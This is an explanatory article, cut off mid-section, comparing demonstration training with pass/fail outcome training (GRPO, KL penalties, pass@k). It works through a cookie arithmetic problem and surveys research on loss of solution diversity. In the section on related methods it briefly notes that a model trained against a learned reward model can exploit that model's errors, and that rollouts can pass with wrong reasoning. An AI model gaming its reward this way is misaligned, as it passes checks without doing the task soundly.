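# What is lost when models learn from pass/fail outcomes instead of demonstrations

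## How do learning from demonstrations and learning from outcomes differ?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. To produce text, a program draws a token from those probabilities, adds it to the sequence and repeats. Developers first train the network to predict an enormous body of text, much of it from the web. This pretraining produces the base model, which continues text but does not dependably answer questions. In an example from Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a base model given "What is the capital of France?" might carry on with the same question about Germany and then Italy.

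Much of the further training that teaches a base model to solve problems on request uses two methods. Demonstration training, also known as supervised fine-tuning (SFT), trains the model to reproduce worked examples token by token. Outcome training, also known as reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), has the model attempt problems itself and rewards an attempt only if a checker passes the final result. A demonstration specifies the steps, their order and the wording as well as the answer, whereas a checker evaluates only the answer. Researchers disagree about whether this difference makes models trained on outcomes lose variety, readability or good explanations, and learning from demonstrations has its own drawbacks.

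### One word problem, trained both ways

*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) introduced GSM8K, a set of 8,500 grade-school math problems with solutions written by people who were told to explain their work as much as possible. In one problem, Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies, and 16 people share them equally. The written solution multiplies 4 by 2 to get 8 dozen, multiplies 8 by 12 to get 96 cookies, and divides 96 by 16 to get 6 cookies per person.

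In demonstration training the model receives the problem and the solution up to some point, and assigns a probability to the token that the human writer put next. The loss at that point is the negative logarithm of the probability. If the model gave the right token a probability of 0.5, the loss is 0.69; at 0.9 it is 0.11. Training adjusts the network's weights to bring the total down:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{demo}}(\pi) = -\sum_{(x,y)\in D}\;\sum_{t}\log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

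Here $x$ is a problem, $y$ its demonstration and $y_t$ the demonstration's $t$-th token. The policy, $\pi$, is the reinforcement learning term for whatever chooses the next action. For a language model, the policy is the model itself, seen as a probability distribution over responses. The formula is the cross-entropy loss used in pretraining, except that developers usually leave the problem's tokens out of the sum. It weights all solution tokens equally. In the written solution, Beth "splits" the cookies, and the loss penalizes a model that favored "divides" just as it would penalize one that favored a wrong number. Multiplying 4 by 24 straight away would also be correct, but the loss doesn't reward it.

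Outcome training needs only the problem and the number 6. The model produces, say, eight complete attempts, or rollouts, each consisting of a chain of thought (the reasoning text before the answer) and a final answer. The chain of thought is worth having. When Cobbe and colleagues trained a model with 6 billion parameters to give the answer directly, the share of problems it solved fell from 20.6% to 5.2%. A verifier, in this case a few lines of code, compares each final answer with 6. Suppose three of the eight pass. Those three earn a reward of 1 and the other five earn 0. The quantity to maximise, as Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) write it in *Select and Improve*, is the expected reward on the model's own samples:

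$$J_{\text{outcome}}(\pi) = \sum_{x\in D}\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[R(x,y)\big],\qquad R(x,y)\in\{0,1\}$$

For a single problem, this is the pass rate, estimated at 3/8 from the eight rollouts. The formula doesn't take into account how a rollout reached its answer, so a rollout can pass with wrong reasoning. In Beth's problem, a rollout that adds the 4 and the 2, ignoring the dozens and the 16 people, also gets 6 and passes. In 2021, Cobbe and colleagues labelled sampled solutions by final answer and found that some had reached the correct one through flawed reasoning.

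The methods also differ in whose text the model learns from. Rollouts are on-policy, meaning that the model being trained wrote them in its current state, while a human solution is off-policy. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (Srivastava and Aggarwal, 2025) explains that during demonstration training, the model always continues from a correct prefix that someone else wrote. In use, it continues from its own text, mistakes included, which it practices in outcome training but not in demonstration training.

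### What three passes out of eight do to the model

To raise the pass rate, training has to turn eight verdicts into changes to the network's weights. The common algorithm for this is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). GRPO scores each rollout against the average of its group:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

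$A_i$ is the "advantage" of rollout $i$ and $G$ is the group size. *DeepSeekMath* took its rewards from a learned scoring model. With a plain verifier, the rewards are ones and zeros, as in *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026). In Beth's case the mean is 0.375 and the standard deviation is 0.484, so each passing rollout gets (1 − 0.375)/0.484 = +1.29 and each failing one gets (0 − 0.375)/0.484 = −0.77. The algorithm applies that number to every token in the rollout, making the tokens of passing rollouts more likely and those of failing rollouts less likely. The rollout that added 4 and 2 gets +1.29 for every token, the same as a sound solution.

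A passing attempt gets a larger advantage when success is rarer. If only one of the eight had passed, its advantage would have been +2.65. If all eight had passed, or all had failed, every reward would have equalled the mean and the model would have learned nothing from the group. This arithmetic underlies the point in *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, that reinforcement learning cannot reinforce an attempt the model never makes.

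GRPO has two brakes. One is a clipping rule that removes the incentive to move a token's probability far from its value when the rollout was sampled. The other is a penalty on KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\sum_{y}\pi(y\mid x)\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

The reference $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is usually the model before outcome training. Suppose that model used two openings for its solutions equally often, and the trained model uses one of them 90% of the time. The divergence is then 0.37, whereas it would be zero if nothing had changed. *DeepSeekMath* gave the penalty a weight of 0.04 and sampled 64 rollouts per question. Other developers omit the penalty, which leaves no term in the objective that distinguishes between passing solutions by their wording. Probability still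 tends to concentrate on a few of them, but why this happens is a separate question.

### Counting success over several attempts

A pass rate of 3/8 describes one attempt at a time. To find out what a model can reach at all, researchers use pass@k, the probability that at least one of k independent attempts is correct. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

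If a model solves a hard problem with probability p = 0.05 on each attempt, its pass@1 is 5%. The chance that all 64 attempts fail at k = 64 is 0.95^64, or about 0.038, so its pass@64 is about 96%.

In practice nobody knows p, and plugging an estimate into the formula gives a biased result. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, instead draw a larger number of samples n, count the c correct ones, and compute the chance that a random choice of k among them includes at least one success:

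$$\text{pass@}k = 1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

With Beth's three passes in eight rollouts, pass@4 is 0.93, while the naive formula with p = 3/8 gives 0.85. Chen and colleagues drew 200 samples per problem and averaged over 164 programming problems. The problems varied widely in difficulty. On three that the paper prints as examples, their 12-billion-parameter model passed with probability 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005 per attempt.

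Two models with the same average can differ in how many problems they solve when given more attempts, which matters when comparing training methods. One model might solve half of a test's problems every time and the rest never, while another might solve every problem half the time. Both have a pass@1 of 50%, but at k = 64 the first is still at 50% and the second is close to 100%. Pass@k at large k therefore gives some indication of how varied a model's attempts are, but it only captures variety that leads to correct answers, and it doesn't show whether successful attempts used the same method or different ones.

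### Who writes the demonstrations

People wrote GSM8K's solutions and, by Lambert's account, most of the roughly 10,000 examples in the demonstration stage of the standard recipe around the launch of ChatGPT. Relying mostly on human-written examples is no longer typical. Tülu 3, an openly documented recipe from 2024, used about a million examples, mostly written by stronger models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B. Model-written text like this is called a teacher trace, and training on it is a form of distillation. Cost is one reason for the change. *Beyond Pipelines* (Sang, Xiao et al., 2025) points out that a complete human record of a long task, such as researching and drafting a report, is prohibitively expensive and often impossible to produce.

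When demonstrations are traces from a teacher model, an experiment's results describe one model copying another. The traces carry the teacher's habits, including any it acquired from outcome training. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) compares versions of Olmo 3, an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI. The demonstrations for Olmo 3's reasoning line came from two teacher models, and those for its chat line came from several GPT models. Neither set can substitute for demonstrations by many human writers, who each have their own way of explaining a sum.

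### Methods in between

Demonstration and outcome training are more similar mathematically than their descriptions suggest. *DeepSeekMath* puts both in one scheme, along with several other methods. Each method raises or lowers the log-probability of some text, token by token, but they differ in where the text comes from and what weight it gets. The table applies the scheme to Beth's problem.

| Method | Who writes the training text | Weight on its tokens |
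|---|---|---|
| Demonstration training | A person or a teacher model | 1 throughout |
| Rejection sampling | The model as it was before this training | 1 if the answer passes, 0 if it fails |
| Online rejection sampling | The current model | 1 if the answer passes, 0 if it fails |
| GRPO with outcome rewards | The current model | +1.29 for three rollouts, −0.77 for five |
| GRPO with step rewards | The current model | Varies from step to step |

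Rejection sampling trains a model on its own successes by sampling solutions, discarding those with wrong answers and running ordinary demonstration training on the rest. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) introduced an early version in *STaR*. They gave a 6-billion-parameter model a handful of worked examples and had it write reasoning for thousands of questions. They then trained it on the reasoning that ended in a correct answer and repeated the cycle with the improved model. *STaR* also shows that this procedure approximates the outcome objective, because a reward of zero removes failed attempts from the gradient just as the filter removes them from the data.

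The loop stalls on problems that the model never solves. Zelikman and colleagues got around this by giving the model the correct answer as a hint, asking for reasoning that led to it, and training on that reasoning with the hint deleted. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, the method reached 72.5%, against 73.0% for a fine-tuned model 30 times larger. A model trained this way literally learns from demonstrations, but the verifier selected them and the model wrote most of them without outside help, so the method is closer to outcome training than its loss function suggests.

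Fine-tuning a model only on its own successful attempts differs from GRPO in two ways, and both affected the results in *DeepSeekMath*. Sampling attempts from the current model clearly beat sampling them once from the starting model, but only late in training, when the two models had become more different. GRPO, which also makes failed attempts less likely, did better still. The tests used a small model, with 1.3 billion parameters, and two mathematics benchmarks.

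Other methods also train the model on its own attempts but take the reward from a different source. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, and developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict which one a person would prefer. The reward model usually gives each response a score $r$, and the predicted probability that a person prefers response 1 to response 2 is $1/(1+e^{-(r_1-r_2)})$. The score can reflect tone, clarity and layout, which a verifier does not measure. But it only approximates human judgement, and the model being trained can learn to exploit its errors.

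A process reward scores each step of the reasoning, so it could mark down the rollout that added 4 and 2 even though the answer passed. When GRPO uses process rewards, each token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores for the steps that end at or after it. Process rewards beat outcome rewards in the *DeepSeekMath* comparison, but somebody has to judge the steps. *DeepSeekMath* reports that about 20% of the labels are wrong in PRM800K, a carefully annotated set of such judgements.

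### The usual order

Developers usually combine the two methods. *Olmo 3* (2025) documents an open training pipeline that follows the most common order, with demonstrations first, then preference pairs, then outcome training. Its developers also ran outcome training directly on the base model, a variant they call RL-Zero, which lets researchers study outcome training without earlier demonstrations. The later stages vary between developers. *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) describes demonstrations followed by three stages almost entirely on checkable problems, with human preferences left to a short final stage. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes moving from demonstrations to training with verifiers. Its developers trained no reward model because they could check responses to every prompt with a program and did not want a reward model's noise to dominate the training signal.

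According to Lambert, a newer training pattern had become popular among large developers by September 2026. After a shared round of demonstrations, they train separate specialists for different domains with more demonstrations and a great deal of reinforcement learning. They then train one final model to combine the specialists' skills. The final model writes its own attempts, and the specialists supply the target probabilities for each token. Kimi K3 used nine specialists and DeepSeek V4 more than ten. The final model therefore uses a form of imitation to learn some of what the specialists learned from outcomes.

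An experiment by Krishnamurthy and colleagues gives one reason to train on demonstrations before outcomes. They taught a 1.5-billion-parameter model an artificial kind of arithmetic in which some problems are easier to solve forwards and others backwards. Models trained on demonstrations of only one strategy levelled off at about 50% to 60% accuracy when outcome training moved on to harder problems. Models trained on demonstrations of both reached at least 95%, mainly because they learned from outcome training which strategy suited which problem. Outcome training also made the models execute the demonstrated strategies more accurately, but no model developed a strategy it had not been shown. The task was deliberately narrow and the model small, so the result does not rule out larger systems discovering new strategies.

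## What does a pass/fail reward leave undecided?

At least three sound methods solve Beth's cookie problem. The human-written solution uses the dozens method, which counts the cookies by the dozen first. The direct method multiplies 4 by 24 and divides by 16. The per-batch method first divides one batch among the 16 people, which gives each person 1.5 cookies, and then multiplies by 4. All three give 6, so the verifier passes them.

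Suppose that before outcome training, a model uses the dozens method 30% of the time, the direct method 15% of the time and the per-batch method 1% of the time, and gets the problem wrong the other 54% of the time. Outcome training should raise the three methods' combined share from 46% towards 100%, but the reward doesn't determine how much of that share should go to each method.

### Every all-correct policy gets the same score

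Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, state this as a theorem. When a pass earns 1 and a failure earns 0, the expected reward on a problem is the total probability of the responses that pass:

$$J(\pi)=\sum_{y\in\mathcal{Y}^{+}(x)}\pi(y\mid x)$$

Here $\mathcal{Y}^{+}(x)$ is the set of passing responses to problem $x$. The sum cannot exceed 1, and it equals 1 for every policy that produces only passing responses. A model that always uses the dozens method therefore scores as well as one that uses each method a third of the time. Both are global maxima, so the objective provides no gradient from one towards the other. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) reaches the same result and describes the objective as flat over the set of fully correct policies.

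The tie also holds for models that sometimes fail. Moving probability from one correct method to another doesn't change the total chance of passing, so a model that uses three correct methods with probabilities 0.30, 0.15 and 0.01 gets the same expected reward as one that uses them with probabilities 0.16, 0.15 and 0.15. GRPO doesn't break the tie, because it gives every passing rollout in a group the same advantage.

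The theorem alone does not imply a loss of variety, because a flat objective is compatible with keeping all three methods. If training concentrates on one of them, the cause must be how training updates the model.

### What happens over eight rollouts

Lochab and colleagues attribute the concentration to sampling. If a model uses a given method with probability $\pi$, an average of $8\pi$ out of eight rollouts will use it, and the chance that it appears at all is $1-(1-\pi)^8$.

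| Method | Probability | Expected rollouts out of 8 | Chance of appearing at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dozens | 0.30 | 2.4 | 94% |
| Direct | 0.15 | 1.2 | 73% |
| Per-batch | 0.01 | 0.08 | 8% |

In 92% of groups, then, the per-batch method earns nothing because no rollout uses it.

To see what the update does with these counts, picture the model as a table with one adjustable score $z$ per method. A softmax turns the scores into probabilities, $\pi(y)=e^{z_y}/\sum_{y'}e^{z_{y'}}$. The advantages in a GRPO group add up to zero, and as a result one step raises a correct method's score by $\eta A^{+}N_y$. Here $\eta$ is the step size, $A^{+}$ the advantage of a passing rollout and $N_y$ the number of rollouts that used the method. A method that appears three times gets three times the push of one that appears once. Averaging over possible groups of $K$ rollouts gives the formula in Lochab and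 colleagues for how the log-ratio of two correct methods changes:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\Delta\log\frac{\pi(y_1)}{\pi(y_2)}\right]=\eta\,A^{+}K\,\big(\pi(y_1)-\pi(y_2)\big)$$

The change is positive whenever $y_1$ is already ahead, and it gets larger as the lead grows. (The formula treats $A^{+}$ as constant, although it varies somewhat with the number of passes in the group.)

In an example group of eight rollouts, three pass using the dozens method, one passes using the direct method and four fail. Passing rollouts get an advantage of +1 and failing ones −1. After one update with a step size of 0.1, treating all failures as one entry in the table, the probability of the dozens method rises from 30% to 43.0% and that of the direct method from 15% to 17.6%. The dozens method goes from 2 to 2.4 times as likely as the direct method, and from 30 to about 40 times as likely as the per-batch method.

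No rollout uses the per-batch method, but its probability first rises from 1% to 1.06%, because the failures lose so much probability that every other entry gains. Its share of the correct answers still drops, from 2.2% to 1.7%. Lochab and colleagues write that a solution which no rollout uses loses probability, and here that happens only later, when there are fewer failures to take probability from.

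A method can eventually become too rare to recover. If the probability of the per-batch method fell to 0.001 and training returned to this problem 20 times, the method would have about a 15% chance of appearing at least once in the 160 rollouts.

Lochab and colleagues tested the mechanism in an artificial setting, a softmax table with three correct outputs. Probability concentrated on whichever correct output was most likely at the start. When the three started equally likely, one still came to dominate, and which one depended on chance in the early samples.

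The cycle can continue after accuracy stops improving. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on the same mathematics problems for 20 passes, with eight rollouts per problem. After the fifth pass, accuracy on held-out problems stayed at around 72%, while the success rate on the training problems rose from 69% to 77%. They argue that the later updates did little except narrow the distribution over correct solutions.

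### Chance or the update rule?

The pull towards the leading method would remain even with unlimited rollouts, because the log-ratio formula is an average and doesn't depend on sampling noise. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, derive a similar equation for noise-free gradient ascent on a softmax table. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, prove the corresponding result for a mixture of fixed strategies with adjustable softmax weights. If two of these strategies tie for the highest reward, the ratio of the more likely one to the less likely one strictly increases throughout training.

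Their proof rests on a quantity that stays constant. For two equally rewarded strategies, the difference $e^{-z_j}-e^{-z_i}$ never changes. That is enough to work out what noise-free training would do to the cookie problem, again treating all failures as one entry:

| Accuracy | Dozens, share of correct answers | Direct | Per-batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 46% (start) | 65% | 33% | 2.2% |
| 95% | 83% | 16% | 0.7% |
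| 99% | 91% | 9% | 0.3% |

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, find the same winner-take-all pattern in the average behavior of GRPO. In their equations, a method gains share among the correct answers only if its share exceeds the sum of all the squared shares. That sum is 0.53 in the cookie example, so the direct method loses share from the first step even though it starts with a third of the correct answers. Wrong answers instead become more evenly spread, because the most common mistake is punished most. At small step sizes, GRPO's clipping rule does not change this behavior.

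But a different update rule removes the pull altogether. Rad and colleagues also consider a step that maximizes the advantage minus a penalty for moving away from the current policy. The solution multiplies each probability by a factor that depends only on the advantage:

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(y)\propto\pi(y)\,e^{\eta A(y)}$$

All the correct methods have the same advantage, so their probabilities grow by the same factor and the ratios between them don't change. At 95% accuracy, the dozens method would still account for 65% of the correct answers and the per-batch method for 2.2%. Barzdukas and colleagues point out that natural gradient ascent, which measures step size by the change in probabilities rather than in scores, produces this kind of update in the limit of small steps.

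Under ordinary gradient ascent, a method's current probability affects its growth in two ways. A common method's score rises faster, and the same rise in score adds more probability to a common method than to a rare one. The multiplicative rule has only the second effect, which by itself keeps ratios fixed. Sinha and colleagues' claim that collapse is inevitable under any optimization algorithm is therefore too strong, although it holds for ordinary gradient ascent on a softmax table.

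Under the multiplicative rule, only sampling noise still causes concentration. Rad and colleagues compare it to genetic drift, the random change in how common a gene variant is in a small population. The size of the fluctuations is inversely proportional to the square root of the group size. In the textbook model of drift, a variant's chance of eventually taking over equals its starting share, so the per-batch method would take over about 2% of the time. Drift can still eliminate methods, but it doesn't systematically favor the leading one.

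Unlike the three methods in the example, a language model's solutions share weights, across problems and across thousands of token choices. Rewarding one solution therefore also changes the probability of others, in ways that neither rule captures. Developers do use ordinary gradient methods on softmax outputs, so it is reasonable to guess that training a language model also favors the leading method, but the percentages above don't predict by how much.

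*Sparse but Critical* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team, compares next-token probabilities before and after outcome training in a 32-billion-parameter model. The probabilities barely changed at more than 83% of positions under DAPO, a variant of GRPO, and at more than 98% under a more conservative recipe. Where they did change, training mostly moved probability among tokens that were already candidates. This is consistent with training reweighting existing solutions, but it can't show which update rule comes closer.

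### What a KL penalty does to the tie

A KL penalty towards the starting model does break the tie, because it makes all-correct policies differ in score. With a penalty of weight $\beta$, the objective becomes the expected reward minus $\beta D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, start from the known formula for its best possible policy:

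$$\pi^{*}(y)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}$$

Dividing the formula for one response by the formula for another gives their ratio:

$$\frac{\pi^{*}(y_1)}{\pi^{*}(y_2)}=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)}\,e^{(R(y_1)-R(y_2))/\beta}$$

If both responses pass, their rewards are equal, so the exponential is 1 and the ratio of their probabilities stays where it started. In the ideal optimum, the dozens, direct and per-batch methods therefore stay at 30 to 15 to 1 for any $\beta$. Changing $\beta$ affects only accuracy, which would be 86% at $\beta=0.5$ and almost 100% at $\beta=0.04$. Dymetman shows that as $\beta$ approaches zero, the optimum approaches the "filtered model", which is the starting model with its failures removed and the remaining probabilities scaled up to sum to 1.

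This keeps the probability of every response above zero at the optimum, which is why *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) describes it as protection against collapse. But a probability above zero can still be far too small to matter in practice.

GX-Chen and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion from the same formula, for two reasons. First, small differences in reward become exponential differences in probability. At $\beta=0.001$, a reward gap of 0.01 makes one response about 22,000 times as likely as another that the starting model considered equally likely. A pure pass/fail verifier creates no such gap between correct answers, but adding a small bonus for brevity or formatting would. The second reason applies directly to pass/fail rewards. When answers earn equal rewards, the optimum keeps their relative probabilities from the starting model, so lowering $\beta$ does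 not make rare methods more likely relative to common ones. They propose raising the reward of good answers that the starting model rarely gives.

Researchers disagree about whether the direction of the KL divergence causes models to lose diversity. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) criticize the usual "reverse" form because it tends to settle on a few modes, and they propose other divergences. GX-Chen and colleagues find that penalizing the forward divergence instead can also produce a concentrated target distribution.

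Whether "designed to collapse" is a fair description of pass/fail training depends on what the optimum is compared with. The optimum is far from the even split between methods that Lochab and colleagues take as the ideal and modify the objective to reach. But it keeps all the variety among correct answers that the starting model had, so the formula cannot explain a trained model whose correct answers have become less varied.

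Dymetman's explanation for that case is that the network may be unable to represent the filtered model. Keeping several methods in exact proportion means coordinating many token choices, while memorizing one good solution is easy. If the varied policy makes even slightly more mistakes, a small penalty won't be enough to preserve it. In the cookie example, the filtered model has a KL divergence of 0.78 from the starting model, and always using the dozens method has a divergence of 1.20. With 0/1 rewards and the weight of 0.04 that *DeepSeekMath* used, the penalties differ by only about 0.02. Always using the dozens method would therefore score higher if it were a little over two percentage points more accurate than the mixture.

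Dymetman demonstrates the effect with sequences of three digits, each 0, 1 or 2, which pass if the first digit equals the last. Nine of the 27 sequences pass. The model picks each digit using only the one before it, so it has no access to the first digit when it picks the third. At $\beta=0.2$ it put 97% of its probability on 000, 111 and 222, and at $\beta=0.1$ it put 97% on 000 alone. This concentration raised the pass rate. The same kind of model passed only 39% of the time when it matched the filtered model as closely as it could, measured by forward KL divergence. Limited memory was only part of the cause, because a model that used both earlier digits, and so could represent the filtered model exactly, also collapsed under gradient ascent when the penalty was small.

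Many recipes, including DAPO, omit the penalty and so do not break the tie. Dymetman cites work arguing that the penalty is too conservative for long chains of thought.

### What demonstrations determine

Demonstration training has no comparable tie. Let $p_D$ be the distribution that the demonstrations come from. The average loss then splits into two parts:

$$-\sum_{y}p_D(y\mid x)\log\pi(y\mid x)=H(p_D)+D_{\text{KL}}(p_D\,\|\,\pi)$$

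The entropy $H(p_D)$ depends only on the demonstrations. The divergence is zero when the model matches their distribution exactly and positive otherwise, so that distribution is the single best policy.

Suppose 100 people solve Beth's problem, 60 by the dozens method, 30 by the direct method and 10 by the per-batch method. The loss from the choice of method alone is 0.90 for a model that reproduces those proportions. It is 1.25 for a model that uses the methods 90%, 9% and 1% of the time, and it grows without limit as a model's use of the dozens method approaches 100%. Outcome training would give all these models the same score if they made no mistakes.

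The best policy under the demonstration loss is only as varied as the demonstrations. If one teacher model wrote all 100 solutions and always used the dozens method, that policy would always use it too. A dataset such as GSM8K supplies one solution per problem, so the model has to infer a mixture of methods from how people solved similar problems.

Barzdukas and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter model on 1,500 transcripts, half in the style of a character called Alice and half in the style of one called Bob. The model then opened its answers as each character about half the time. Training on pass/fail outcomes, using questions that only Alice answered, raised her share to nearly 100%. This second result does not test what happens when two solutions are equally good, because Bob refused those questions and received no reward.

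### How much information an example carries

Demonstrations can settle so many more details because each one carries more information. A verdict of pass or fail is worth at most one bit, the amount in a fair coin toss. If the model passes with probability $p$, the average information in the verdict is

$$H(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

At a pass rate of 3/8, a pass/fail reward provides an average of 0.95 bits of information. At 1%, it provides only 0.08 bits, because failure was almost certain. The maximum is one bit, regardless of the rollout's length. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) notes that a rollout can contain hundreds of thousands of tokens and still yield a single binary reward.

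A demonstration carries information in every token the model could not already predict. A token to which the model gave a probability of 0.5 carries one bit, so a solution of 500 such tokens carries 500 bits. At a probability of 0.8 per token, the total is still about 160 bits.

*LoRA Without Regret* (2025), from the AI company Thinking Machines, uses this reasoning to predict how much network capacity outcome training needs. LoRA leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small matrices added to them. One experiment used about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 rollouts each, so the verdicts supplied at most 320,000 bits. The smallest LoRA add-on for the company's 8-billion-parameter model had 3 million parameters, and outcome training with add-ons that small matched training of the whole network. In demonstration training on large datasets, small add-ons ran out of capacity and learned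 more slowly. By the same count, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which was trained on outcomes without prior demonstrations, received at most 5.3 million bits from 5.3 million rollouts.

The number of bits in a training signal doesn't measure how useful they are. Many of the bits in a human solution to Beth's problem concern whether she "splits" or "divides" the cookies, and a learner who only needs the right answer can ignore them. The verdict's single bit is entirely about correctness, which helps explain how outcome training can work so well with so little information. But the verifier gives no information about choices that don't affect the answer, including the method, the order of the steps and the wording of the explanation.

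The verifier supplies at most one bit per rollout, but that doesn't limit how much the model can change. GRPO reinforces everything in a passing rollout, including incidental wording, so many updates can greatly change habits that the verifier never measured.

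## Does outcome training narrow the range of solutions?

In the cookie problem, training raised accuracy but made the rarest method even rarer. If real models behave the same way, a trained model should beat its base model on a single attempt but gain less from extra attempts, because more of them repeat the same approach. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern when they compared pass@k before and after outcome training. Given enough attempts, the base models solved more problems than the trained ones.

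### Where the curves cross

The mathematics experiments used Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 8B. Other developers had already trained versions of these models with GRPO on GSM8K and on MATH, a set of competition problems, without first training them on demonstrations. The six tests ranged from GSM8K to the 30 problems of AIME 2024, a US competition for strong high-school students. Each model had up to 128 or 1,024 attempts per problem, depending on the test.

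The trained models led at k = 1, but the base models caught up when k reached the tens or hundreds, and then pulled ahead. On Minerva, a set of 272 undergraduate-level science and mathematics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 percentage points at k = 128. Programming problems and mathematics problems with pictures gave similar curves, although the starting models in those tests already had instruction training.

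Yue and colleagues also ran their own training, using GRPO on 2,000 olympiad-level problems, and tested the 7-billion-parameter model on 821 others as it went along:

| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Most of the accuracy gain came in the first 150 steps, and most of the loss in pass@256 came later. In a comparison of six models trained with different algorithms, including the 150-step GRPO model, three had a pass@256 above the base model's, by at most 0.6 points. A short run therefore doesn't necessarily reduce coverage (the share of problems a model solves at least once).

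Yue and colleagues concluded that outcome training, as currently practiced, makes solutions the base model could already produce more likely and adds no new ones. On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, while the trained model solved 19 of those 23 and no others. The base model also assigned high probability to the trained model's solutions, but the researchers checked this on only two problems.

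Lower randomness explains only part of the gap. The trained model improved slightly when its sampling temperature was raised to make its outputs as unpredictable as the base model's, but it still did worse than the base model. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.001 left pass@1 about the same and made pass@128 much lower, although in the ideal optimum such a penalty preserves the relative probabilities of correct solutions.

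### Problems gained and problems lost

A softmax gives every possible text some probability, so a base model could produce any solution given unlimited attempts. The practical question is whether it produces a correct one in a realistic number of attempts. *The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) therefore compared the starting and trained versions of models problem by problem, counting the problems that both solved at least once, those that only the trained version solved and those that only the starting version solved.

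Their main test case was ProRL, a 2025 project whose developers argued that long outcome training creates new abilities, particularly where the starting model is weak. ProRL started from a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had already been trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces. Its training combined GRPO with a KL penalty and periodically reset the penalty's reference model. Four researchers co-wrote both the ProRL paper and the retest.

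| Trained model | Solved by both | Gained | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL 1.5B, version 1 | 2,400 | 36 | 163 |
| ProRL 1.5B, version 2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 |
| AceReason-Nemotron 7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 |
| Skywork-OR1 7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 |
| AceReason-Nemotron 14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus 14B | 2,474 | 16 | 23 |

Each model had between 1,024 and 8,192 attempts per problem. Losses outnumbered gains in every row. The ProRL models lost 6% to 7% of the problems their starting model could solve, while the 14-billion-parameter models lost about 1%. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as the last row's 16 to 23 would occur about a third of the time.

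ProRL's best evidence came from Reasoning Gym, a collection of generated puzzles. On a hard graph-coloring task, ProRL solved 96% of puzzles on the first attempt and its starting model solved 12%, but both reached 100% with 2,048 attempts. On a task about counting animals' legs, ProRL solved 28% on the first attempt and the starting model solved 4%, but with 1,024 attempts the starting model reached 40% and ProRL only 30%. On three other tasks, ProRL kept its lead at the largest number of attempts tested, so long training did extend what the model could solve in some areas.

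Some of the apparent gains on these puzzles come from formatting. ProRL had trained on Reasoning Gym and had learned the answer format its checker accepted, while the starting model often gave its answer in a form the checker rejected. Wu and colleagues clarified the instructions and accepted more formats before measuring these results. They suggest the remaining gains may come from combining steps that the starting model could already do separately but rarely got right together.

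They also trained one 7-billion-parameter model both ways on the same dataset. On Minerva, with 256 attempts per problem, outcome training let the model solve 12 problems that the original model couldn't, but it lost 34 that the original could solve. Demonstration training gained 28 and lost 18. The outcome-trained model was still more accurate on the first attempt, at 40.8% versus 36.0%. Demonstrations can also teach a model things it didn't know, so the demonstration-trained model's better coverage doesn't by itself show that it preserved more of the original variety.

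### One success in eight is enough

*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, by Yuan and colleagues, gives a reason why coverage falls even while a model is learning. If a single attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the gain in pass@k from a small increase in $p$ is

$$\frac{d}{dp}\left[1-(1-p)^k\right]=k(1-p)^{k-1}$$

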